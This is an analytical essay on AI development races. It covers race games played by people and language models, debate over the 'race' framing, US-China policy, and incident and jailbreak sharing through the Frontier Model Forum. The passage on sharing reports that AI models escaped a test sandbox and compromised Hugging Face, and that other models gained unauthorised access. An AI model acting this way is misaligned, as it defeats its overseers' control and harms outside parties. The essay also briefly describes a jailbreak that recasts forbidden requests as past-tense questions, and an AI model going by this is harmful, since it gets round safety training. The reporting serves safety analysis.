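The last round decided the race. The companies would have tied if both had made the same choice, with an expected payoff of 43.3 each if they chose Safe, or 37.1 each and more risk if they chose Unsafe. The last round was therefore a prisoner's dilemma, although real players would not know that it was the last.

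Over a whole race, the incentives depend on the maximum risk. The table shows a company's average payoff if each company sticks to one choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 |

A company that always plays Safe against an Unsafe rival gets only 5.4. If companies could choose only between these two strategies, both playing Unsafe would be the only equilibrium when the maximum risk is below about 52%, and both playing Safe would be the only equilibrium when it is above about 92%. In between, both outcomes would be equilibria, much as with the cutoffs between racing and pacing.

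Companies can also respond to each other, so unconditional caution is a poor strategy. Against a rival that is always Safe, a company can choose Unsafe once, play Safe from then on and win by half a step at very little risk. Caution can last only if companies are willing to retaliate.

### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each person played one race against another participant, with a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. On average, people chose Unsafe 64% of the time at the lowest risk and 56% at each of the two higher ones. Many therefore kept taking risks even where two players who both chose Unsafe could expect about a ninth of what two cautious players would earn.

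The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, would affect how they played. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns, so those findings need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

The clearest pattern is that people were more likely to choose Unsafe after a rival had done so. In one analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. Part of this link may arise because some pairs were more reckless throughout. In an analysis that allows for differences between pairs, the link is weaker and narrowly misses statistical significance. People who began with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

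The evidence that people take more risk when they are behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with about 26% lower odds of that player choosing Unsafe. This result is barely significant, and it loses significance when players' first choices are excluded. After rounds in which only that player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again rose slightly with the player's lead.

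To explain these patterns, the researchers built an evolutionary model, in which players tend to copy whichever strategies earn more. It has four strategies. Two are always Safe and always Unsafe. The other two copy the rival's previous choice, and differ only in whether they start with Safe or Unsafe. A player compares its payoff with another player's and switches to the other's strategy with probability

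1 / (1 + exp(−*β* × *D*))

where *D* is how much more the other player earns and *β* is how strongly earnings influence copying. Players also switch at random now and then.

When *β* is 2, players almost always adopt the strategy of someone who earns noticeably more. Always Unsafe then dominates when the maximum risk is 10%. At 60%, the dominant strategy is to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% it is to start with Safe and then copy the rival. This last strategy succeeds partly because of an odd feature of the rules. Against a rival that always chooses Unsafe, it stays half a step behind, loses the race and keeps an average of 16.6 points, while matching the rival from the start would yield only 6.8.

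People switched less sharply. The model fits their choices best when *β* is only 0.01, which gives a player a 55% chance of copying someone who earns 20 points more. A fit this noisy is weak evidence that people were using these strategies, because players who picked among the four at random would also choose Unsafe about half the time. The model does show that copying a rival can keep Unsafe play going among players who have no special taste for risk.

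### What language models did

Pham and colleagues tested seven models, each playing against copies of itself. The models were two small ones from OpenAI (GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano), three of Google's Gemini Flash models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The paper's title calls them frontier models, but several are small, cheap versions, and by late 2026 there were stronger models than any of them.

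Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Sonnet 5, 33% for Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. The Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People were in the middle at 56%. The next table shows how the rates changed with the maximum risk for the five models with published figures. The last row is for the evolutionary model with *β* set to 2.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
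|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |

Opus 5 came closest to the evolutionary model's abrupt switch. It chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

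Even a model with a humanlike average could behave quite differently from people. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of each race into eleven common patterns, excluding races that fitted none. People showed all eleven patterns, while every race by Opus 5 fell into two. A rival's last choice was by far the best predictor of what people did next, and it was also the best predictor for Sonnet 5. For GPT-5-nano it hardly mattered, and the gap between the players predicted much more.

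Instructions could outweigh all of this. When the prompt described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. Pham and colleagues checked this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older and smaller model outside the main group. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the state of the race after a further move only 22% of the time. These results are a poor guide to how people would act, or to how a model would act under different instructions.

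Pham and colleagues tested only the two OpenAI models in races with three to five companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Neither model showed a steady effect of adding companies, but the researchers ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size.

The larger games also change the payoffs. The companies still divide 4 points a round, so when all five choose Safe, each receives 0.8 and spends 1 on precautions, for a net loss of 0.2, whereas in a two-player game each would gain 1. A difference between group sizes could come from these payoffs as easily as from the number of rivals. Within the larger games, GPT-5-nano took more risk when it was behind, choosing Unsafe 33% of the time in last place and 20% in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano's rate barely changed with its position.

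### How far the game resembles the real contest

In the game, failure hurts only the company that took the risk, which is the biggest difference from the danger that worries AI developers. Han's group defended this choice in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), arguing that the risks of racing to lead in one application of AI fall more on individual developers or users than on everyone. That argument seems reasonable for a faulty product but not for a catastrophe.

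In the experiment, a failure harms only the player who causes it, which gives players a stronger reason to be careful than a company would have if others bore much of the damage. It is therefore discouraging that people still chose Unsafe more than half the time. But a shared disaster would also harm whoever lost the race, so each company would have a reason to want its rival to be careful too. The experiment cannot show how much weight people would give that reason.

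The stakes were also small. A hundred points were worth £2, and people may take risks with £2 that they would not take with a company. Companies also have boards, lawyers and safety staff, and their races last for years. In the game, being half a step ahead can be worth 100 points. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this research, points out that most existing models assume a winner-takes-all contest, whereas several AI developers may be able to succeed side by side. If so, falling slightly behind would hurt a company much less than it hurts a player.

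The tendency to answer a rival in kind seems more likely to carry over to companies than any particular rate of Unsafe play. Fernández Domingos and Han note that people often behave this way in repeated prisoner's dilemmas too. If companies do the same, the first visible shortcut could add to its own risk by leading rivals to take shortcuts, while visible restraint could encourage some restraint in return.

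### Adding promises, penalties and talk

Players in these experiments could not talk or make agreements, and Fernández Domingos and Han leave the study of commitments and monitoring to future work. For now, the evidence on both comes from theory and other games.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) added pledges to the evolutionary race. Two developers can agree to be Safe. If one breaks the agreement, either an outside institution slows it down or its partner does, which also slows the partner. Developers that refuse to pledge face no penalty, but they gain little by refusing because the most successful strategy at intermediate risk is to be Safe only towards those who pledge and to punish those who cheat.

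In the version without pledges, the outcome depends on the risk that a winner who always played Unsafe loses everything. When Unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as Safe, players get the highest payoff from everyone playing Unsafe if that risk is below 33%. If it is above 78%, they come to play Safe on their own. Between those values, they would do better as a group by playing Safe, but they drift towards Unsafe. Pledges reduce Unsafe play in this middle range without suppressing it below 33%, whereas a penalty on all Unsafe play can suppress it there too. If punishing others lowers the punisher's own payoff too much for the effect it has, some developers start to pledge and then cheat.

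Han and colleagues count this freedom to take risks as an advantage because regulators may not know how dangerous a technology is. But they measure the common good by what the developers earn, and people outside the race could see a 30% chance of failure very differently. Their model also assumes that a developer can tell when its partner has cheated.

Penalties have mixed effects on real people. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) ran 360 versions of a game in which group members can pay into a fund that benefits them all. The 7,100 participants contributed more when they could pay to fine one another. In the first wave of experiments, average contributions rose from 73% to 80% of what participants had. But fines cost both sides money, and the groups' earnings fell on average. In the second wave,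 the effect on a standard measure of those earnings ranged from a 44% fall to a 29% rise.

Whether people could talk to each other was the best predictor of whether fines would help. Longer games made fines more effective only when people could talk. In this game, unlike the AI race, each person's restraint directly benefits everyone, which makes it a closer match for shared safety. The results suggest that developers who can punish each other but can't discuss what they expect may waste much of the effort they put into punishment.

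Players often fail to agree even when they can talk. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and AI companies and negotiate freely. In only a few sessions did teams agree to slow down or to develop the most powerful AI jointly, and they often broke those agreements. The best outcomes came after teams had spent years of game time building trust and had made treaties with strong verification.

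These are the recollections of the people who ran the sessions, not the results of a controlled experiment. The game may also encourage cheating, because the facilitator can ask each party in secret whether it will keep to a treaty. Still, many players already knew about AI safety, and those playing companies spent much of their time telling governments how important it was. In almost every session, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most powerful AI the option to wait because of safety concerns, and no team took it.

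## How describing AI development as a race narrows the choices

The model by Armstrong and colleagues and the laboratory game each have a single winner because the researchers wrote the rules that way. Real AI development has no such rules, but companies and governments often call it a race. Critics argue that this leads them to overlook choices they still have. Someone who believes that only the first to finish will count is likely to see most forms of cooperation as mistakes.

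### From a metaphor to a policy

Describing AI development as a race implies that it has one track, one finish line and one winner. According to Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*, the US government treats AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor". Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, note that the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 makes global dominance its main goal and compares AI to the space race. The space race had an obvious end, when someone planted a flag on the Moon, but Arbel and Tokson see no such moment in AI, where each new capability leads to another.

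If AI development is a race in which only the finishing order counts, speed becomes the measure of success. A developer that slows down for testing appears to be losing, however much safer its systems become. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, reasoned this way when he called military AI a race in which "speed wins". He judged moving too slowly a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning systems that do not fully pursue the goals people intend.

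Describing AI development as a race makes people overlook other options. In a race, a slowdown by everyone or a joint project has no winner. A company that builds specialised systems, for example to design medicines, does not count as a competitor, and sharing the benefits looks like giving away the prize. Arbel and Tokson add safety standards and agreements on military AI to the options that make no sense if the only goal is to finish first.

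Money and policy can then make the assumptions harder to reverse. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced AI spending of $650 billion for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. A company that has committed such sums because it expects to lead will find it hard to slow down, because it needs the revenue to cover them. Rival governments may each read the other's investment as a threat and invest more in response, which international relations scholars call a security dilemma. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes US technology controls and China's responses as a snowball effect already under way. Arbel and Tokson call the race metaphor a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it.

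The early steps of this argument follow almost from the meaning of the word "race", but the evidence that people actually lose sight of their options is mixed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article from spring 2026, shows that race language has supported opposite policies. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to keep China from building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Under President Trump, the White House adviser David Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips abroad. Describing AI development as a race set the aim of beating China without settling what that would involve.

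Describing AI development as a race can even support cooperation. In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill to let American developers share information about security threats, including loss of control over advanced systems. Banks defended the bill by calling the AI race one that America "can't afford to lose" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies*, 2026). This suggests that talk of a race with China makes it easier for American companies to cooperate with each other, though it makes cooperation between the two countries harder.

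The race framing narrows choices most clearly in fights over regulation. In 2024 a campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on the Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and cite competition with it as a reason to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. Transformer also recalls a *New Yorker* report that in 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. These examples show people using the race to argue against other options, but not how many listeners they persuaded.

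### Race talk and real races

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh made this criticism early, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), where they considered the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race. They wrote the paper in late 2017, soon after China announced that it aimed to be a world leader in AI by 2030.

Describing AI development as a race can do harm even if nobody is racing. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), drawing on earlier work, warns that people who believe they are in a race come to see ethical considerations as obstacles and stop thinking of AI research as a project that countries could share. A real race adds pressure to cut corners on safety and governance, and it raises the risk of conflict.

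Race rhetoric and an actual race call for different remedies. If there is only rhetoric, researchers and officials can help by describing the situation more accurately, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh asked the research community to do part of that work. Rivals who are really racing need some reason to trust each other to hold back, and changing how people describe the situation won't give them one. But rhetoric can also start a race, so correcting a false description early may be easier than negotiating later.

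### Are the United States and China racing to the same goal?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2025 paper that has since become a book chapter, Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of China racing to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument, which starts from the point that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win.

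Chinese leaders seem more interested in getting companies to adopt AI than in building AGI. In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke reported in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was close. They found no sign of a large state project to build it, and reported that the country's leaders had not made it a national priority. According to their report, the leaders wanted companies to adopt AI so that the economy would depend less on cheap exports. Transformer found the same emphasis in 2026. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI plan, does not mention AGI, and the five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for it.

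The Chinese government had made no concerted effort to pool computing power, a step Transformer considers necessary for a serious state programme. The Chinese developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. According to Brookings, Chinese firms compete mainly to make models cheaper to run, spread them widely and build them into cars, phones and robots.

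CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, disagrees. It argues that China has not played down its state-backed pursuit of AGI and is following several routes at once, including large language models, brain-inspired systems and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. Several leading Chinese scientists think the embodied route is the most promising. Brookings, too, names the founder of DeepSeek and the chief executive of Alibaba as exceptions to the general lack of interest in AGI as a turning point.

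Both accounts could be right. A government can fund research on AGI without believing that whoever gets there first will dominate the world. The publications that offer evidence against a race are also not fully independent of each other, because Ó hÉigeartaigh worked on the research behind the Transformer article, and Rendall and colleagues rely heavily on the same work. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that policy debates in Beijing are closed, so outsiders have to infer intentions from published texts. A phrase missing from an economic plan is weak evidence that there is no secret programme. The lack of a drive to concentrate computing power is probably better evidence, since large data centres are hard to hide.

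Events in September 2026 offer evidence both that race language narrows the choices and that it leaves room for cooperation. On 13 September, a reporter asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Less than two weeks later, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The next round was due in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

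In October, Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence. They also doubted that Washington had consistently acted as if it were in a race, because it had repeatedly loosened its chip export controls. Brookings adds that Beijing then limited imports of these chips to protect its own chip industry. Neither decision fits well with a belief that a lead of a few months would be decisive.

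China could still start racing because American officials insist that it already is. The evidence for this is thin but direct. Samm Sacks of the research organisation New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

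Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that American companies are racing each other to AGI, and say that the companies use China as a justification. A more accurate picture of China would take away that justification, but the companies would still compete for the same customers and staff.

### What a name can change

The best-known evidence that a label can change behaviour comes from *The Name of the Game* (2004), by the psychologists Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross. American college students played several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, which the experimenters called the "Community Game" for some and the "Wall Street Game" for others. The rules and payoffs were the same. In the first round, about two thirds cooperated under the community name and about one third under the Wall Street name.

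Acquaintances had nominated some of the students as likely to cooperate and others as likely to defect. Their nominations predicted very little, and they greatly underestimated the effect of the name. A second experiment, with Israeli pilots and Hebrew versions of the names, produced a similar pattern.

In *Social Framing Effects* (2012), Tore Ellingsen and colleagues again found more cooperation in a "Community Game" than in a "Stock Market Game". But the difference disappeared when the players moved one after the other, or when only one of them controlled their own choice. Anna Dreber and colleagues (2013) ran three large experiments with the dictator game, in which one person divides money and the other has no say. The game's name had no effect there either. The name apparently affects cooperation by changing what people expect others to do, not how much they want to cooperate.

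This fits the stag hunt better than the prisoner's dilemma, in which purely selfish players would make the same choice whatever they expected of each other. Many participants evidently preferred to cooperate as long as the other person did. In the stag hunt between two developers, a firm needs its trust in its rival to be at least two thirds to stay careful. A label that lowered that trust from 70% to 35% would make the firm switch to recklessness, even though no payoff had changed.

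The effect on companies and states is probably smaller. The participants played for small sums and had little besides the name from which to predict how others would behave. Developers have years of experience with their rivals, and boards and lawyers review their decisions. The experimenters also chose the name for the participants, whereas companies and governments choose how to describe their own situation. An executive who calls AI a race may be announcing a plan to go fast, in which case that plan led to both the word and the speed.

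The results from games in which players take turns also suggest that a label's effect is limited. If a label matters mainly when players cannot see each other's moves, letting developers observe one another may do more good than persuading them to use a word other than "race".

Governments seem to care what AI is called. The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If labels have any effect, this one may not help, because it names the whole technology after the supposed finish line of the race.

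### The case for calling it a race

Defenders of the word "race" can concede much of this. Their case requires only that a lead is valuable and that a rival could take it, whether or not China is racing today. There is good evidence that Chinese companies are trying to catch up. Anthropic has accused three of them of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, so that they could train their own systems on the answers.

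The best-known argument for racing comes from *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could let a dictatorship last indefinitely, and urged the United States to compete fiercely to stay ahead. The argument is partly that a lead would help with safety. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Aschenbrenner writes that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". The leader could use some of its lead for extra alignment work at the most dangerous stage, and could negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

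A country that slowed its AI development alone might only leave decisions about the technology to someone less careful. The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives this some support, because in it a wider lead makes the winner safer when everyone's capability is public.

Officials made similar claims in 2026. Trump said winning would help deal with the risks of AI. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. Vice President JD Vance had earlier worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. If these officials are right about the stakes, dropping the word "race" would not change the incentives, and it might be dangerous if only one side relaxed.

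Aschenbrenner's plan makes the world safer only if the leader stops racing at the right moment and uses up its lead, which looks like losing to anyone who thinks of AI as a race. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would choose to do so, since it has shown little concern for whether a superintelligent system would be properly aligned. They add that China might attack before the United States reached that point, and that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home.

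A lead may not last long enough to use, either. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which used the same general approach. Arbel and Tokson argue that o1 helped its rivals just by proving that the approach worked. In their view, a country could secure a permanent victory only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it into submission. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* asks people who favour racing what they would do after winning, other than stand by while the loser catches up.

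One argument for racing is that AI may soon improve itself. If each system helps to build a better one, even a short lead might grow until nobody could close it. Nick Bostrom called an advantage large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage", as *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* explains. Arbel and Tokson accept that self-improvement is the strongest argument for a lasting lead, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let others catch up. Rendall and colleagues take the possibility of very rapid growth more seriously, but see it as a reason not to race, because people could lose control of the resulting systems.

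### Other ways to describe the situation

Arbel and Tokson would keep the idea of American leadership but judge it by how useful, reliable and safe the country's AI is. Companies would still compete, and some customers would reward them for being careful. This proposal would require the least change, but it depends on buyers being able to recognise safety, which Askell and colleagues doubted.

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues explore a larger change in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. Economists call something a public good if nobody can keep others from benefiting and one person's benefit leaves no less for the rest. A stable climate and the eradication of a disease are examples. If a safety technique prevents a worldwide disaster, everyone benefits, including rivals who paid nothing towards it.

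Calling safety a public good draws attention to options that are easy to miss when AI development is described as a race. Companies bear the full cost of safety research but receive only part of the benefit, so governments have a reason to pay for it. A powerful country might also pay for it out of self-interest, even if nobody else helps, if it gains enough from avoiding a disaster.

Rivalry remains under this description, but the problem of free riders replaces the fear of losing a race, because companies and countries would be tempted to let others do the work. Blomquist and colleagues raise other difficulties. Some safety research also makes systems more capable, which gives developers a reason to keep it secret. Calling safety everyone's responsibility could let the few leading companies and states avoid theirs. Poorer countries may also worry that strict safety requirements will hold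 back their development.

Rendall and colleagues also discuss whether developers could concentrate on systems that help defenders more than attackers, or governments could place the most advanced research in a single international project, as American officials proposed for atomic energy after the Second World War. That proposal failed, and an AI project would probably meet the same obstacles. They think joint research on safety might succeed even if the more ambitious plans do not, because it would make whoever builds advanced AI first better able to control it.

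### Are the payoffs fixed?

Much of the disagreement over calling AI development a race is about whether the payoffs are fixed or depend partly on what the participants believe. If the first to develop advanced AI will gain nearly all the benefits, "race" is accurate, and avoiding the word achieves little. The description does real harm if that belief is wrong, or if it comes true only because people act on it.

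The game between two developers shows how much this belief can matter. Being reckless alone pays 3 in the stag hunt and 5 in the prisoner's dilemma, while the other payoffs are the same. Suppose a firm puts the chance that the first will take nearly everything at *w*. It then expects 3 + 2*w* from being reckless alone. If it thinks its rival will be cautious with probability *p*, caution pays when

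4*p* ≥ *p*(3 + 2*w*) + 2(1 − *p*)

which means *p* ≥ 2 / (3 − 2*w*).

| Believed chance that the first takes nearly everything | Trust needed for caution to pay |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 25% | 80% |
| 40% | 91% |
| 50% | 100% |
| More than 50% | no amount is enough |

Two firms that put the chance of a single finish line at 60% would therefore both be reckless, even if they trusted each other completely and the true chance were zero. The numbers are only illustrative, but the example shows that believing in a single finish line can do more harm than distrust, because a rival's assurances can't offset that belief.

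Beliefs also affect how bad losing seems, which is called enmity in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Someone who expects a Chinese lead to mean enslavement is close to full enmity, the level at which teams in the model take the fewest precautions. Public discussion could plausibly raise or lower enmity, although the model treats it as fixed.

Spending can change how much a company loses by waiting. A company that has signed long contracts for computing power loses more than one that has not, even if its executives later decide that AI development was never a race. By then it is too late to restore the earlier incentives by describing AI development differently, and only new contracts, subsidies or rules would restore them.

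Evidence on how long leads last would help most in judging whether AI development is a race. If rivals keep catching up within months even as AI takes over more of the research, the benefit of coming first is probably modest. If the leader's advantage grows with each new model, those who call it a race will have the better case. DeepSeek followed OpenAI quickly, which favours the critics, but people still did most of the research then.

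Researchers could also test whether China responds to American talk of a race by checking whether Chinese spending, secrecy or state control of computing power rose after American officials declared one. Timing alone would not show that the declarations caused the rise, because chip controls and new models often arrived in the same months. Chinese officials' accounts of why they made their decisions would be better evidence, but those may take decades to emerge.

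Researchers could test the effect of the word "race" more directly by giving AI executives and officials briefings that differ only in whether they call the situation a race, then asking them to list their options and choose one. Some participants could also see their rivals' choices before deciding. If the word affected only the participants who couldn't see those choices, developers would gain more from showing each other what they are doing than from agreeing on what to call it.

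## Sharing information and testing one another's models

A developer gives up little by warning its rivals about a group of hackers, and the warning may protect every company the group attacks next. Deciding whether to tell rivals about an unreleased model is harder, because they might respond by slowing down or by speeding up.

### What developers could share

| Information | Who gains | What a rival could exploit | Why a firm might withhold it |
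|---|---|---|---|
| Threats, such as a group that uses fake accounts to misuse models | Every firm the group might turn to next, and the public | Very little | A warning may expose customers' data or the firm's ways of catching attackers |
| Flaws, such as a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety training | Firms whose models have the same flaw, and their users | The rival could tell customers about the weakness | The trick may leak before anyone has fixed the flaw |
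| Incidents, such as a model that breaks into a computer during a test | Firms that run similar tests | The rival could use the story to win customers | Lawsuits, penalties and embarrassment |
| Safety methods, such as a better way to train models to refuse dangerous requests | Everyone, if other firms adopt the method | The rival saves research costs, and the method may improve its products | The firm paid for the work and may want to sell its model as the safer one |
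| Capability levels, such as the test scores of an unreleased model | Governments and others who need time to prepare | The rival learns how close the race is and perhaps which approach works | The firm loses the advantage of surprise |

Information about threats is the easiest to share because developers face the same attackers. Information about flaws in their models is more sensitive. Models from different companies often have the same weaknesses, so a firm that finds one in its own model has probably learned something about its rivals' models too. OpenAI (2025) found that rewriting a forbidden request as a question about the past could fool several of its own models and two of Anthropic's. But anyone who reads a description of such a trick could use it, so the sender has to trust every recipient to keep it secret.

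Companies sometimes disclose incidents that embarrass them. In July 2026, OpenAI said that its models had escaped a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access during testing, after being accidentally connected to the internet, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Other developers can use such accounts to check their own test environments. However, OpenAI could hardly have kept its incident secret, because the victim was another company. Nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents without an outside victim go unreported.

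A competitor could directly use a firm's capability results, and also its safety methods, since some safety research makes models more capable. A firm that reveals its unreleased models gives up a possible head start, although in Fudenberg and Koh's model it may still gain by letting its rival keep pacing itself.

### How the Frontier Model Forum works

The main channel for sharing is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications*. It still had the same six members in May 2026. To join, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale and that it has a record of commitment to safety, according to the Forum's *Membership*. SpaceX and the Chinese developers are not members.

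The Forum had a mandate to arrange information sharing from the start, but its members took 20 months to sign an agreement. They did so in March 2025, after working with their lawyers on its scope and on legal protections, as the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains. The agreement is voluntary and covers three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that make a model less safe or secure. They include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in the data used for training.
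- Threats are attempts to manipulate frontier models or gain unauthorised access to them. A member might share the identity of a suspected attacker or the technical traces of an attack.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human control.

These categories leave gaps. Incidents have no category of their own, although a member could share the flaw or threat behind one. The agreement also doesn't cover a model's general progress. A member could tell the others that its next model is unusually good at designing pathogens, but the three categories don't include how soon that model will be ready or how far ahead it is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether pacing can survive depends on that kind of information.

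The Frontier Model Forum has built what it calls legal and technical infrastructure, meant to keep the exchanges confidential, protect trade secrets and keep members within competition law. Members may use what they receive only for purposes related to safety and security. The Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses, including detecting threats, testing models, strengthening safeguards and doing safety research. A member that receives a collection of jailbreaks could therefore train its model to resist them, but should not use the collection to make the model more attractive to customers in other ways. A breach would be hard to detect because the same training can do both, and the brief mentions no penalty for breaches.

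In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had shared material including security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. It had also used the information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about biology or computer security that could come from either a researcher or an attacker. Its *Progress Update* said the Forum planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership next.

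Outsiders cannot check how well any of this works. The update omits the number of warnings, who sent them and how quickly the recipients acted. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a member held back something important. In May the Forum wrote that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it gave no example that an outsider could examine. Much of the secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. The Forum could still publish the number of warnings and the typical time to a fix without revealing the flaws.

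### Sharing, reporting and responding

In its May brief, the Forum distinguishes incident response, incident reporting and information sharing, which people often confuse. Suppose a model escapes from a test environment. Incident response is the work the developer's own staff do, perhaps with outside specialists, to cut off the model's access and repair the damage. Incident reporting means notifying a public authority, if the event is serious enough to meet a legal threshold. Information sharing means telling rivals how the model got out so that they can check their own systems. Developers can also share information when nothing has gone wrong.

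The Forum argues that the rules for voluntary sharing and mandatory reporting should stay separate. If joining a sharing group meant having to report more to regulators, a company would tell the group less. Near misses and weak warning signs would therefore fit better in voluntary channels, while mandatory reports would cover clearly defined events. The Forum also points out that a duty to report does not by itself give anyone the staff or skill to respond.

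This arrangement is sensible because engineers will speak more freely about a small mistake if it cannot lead to a fine, and an authority that receives thousands of trivial reports may miss a serious one. But it also suits the Forum's members, because it lets them decide what regulators learn about everything below the threshold. A series of near misses may be the best warning of a disaster, and if only competitors see it, it will help only as far as they choose to act on it.

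### Warning each other about copying

The members have also used the Forum to protect their business. In 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI began sharing information about rivals that copy their models through distillation, as City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* reported, citing Bloomberg. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities cheaply. The copier needs many answers from the stronger model, and therefore many accounts, as in Anthropic's complaint about three Chinese companies. A copier that loses its accounts at one developer can open new ones at another, so each developer benefits from the others' warnings.

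American developers have a clear commercial motive to stop the copying. They have spent enormous sums on models that they expect customers to pay for, and City AM names Pinterest and Airbnb among the companies that have tried cheaper Chinese ones. The developers also have a safety argument, because a copy may acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards, but they would have wanted to stop the copying even if every copy were harmless.

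This kind of cooperation needs very little trust. A cheap copy of OpenAI's model can take customers from Anthropic too, so Anthropic gains by helping OpenAI prevent it, even if OpenAI never helps in return. A warning also gives away nothing that Anthropic could have sold. The Forum's legal arrangements were already in place by then, so cooperating was probably easier than it would have been in 2023.

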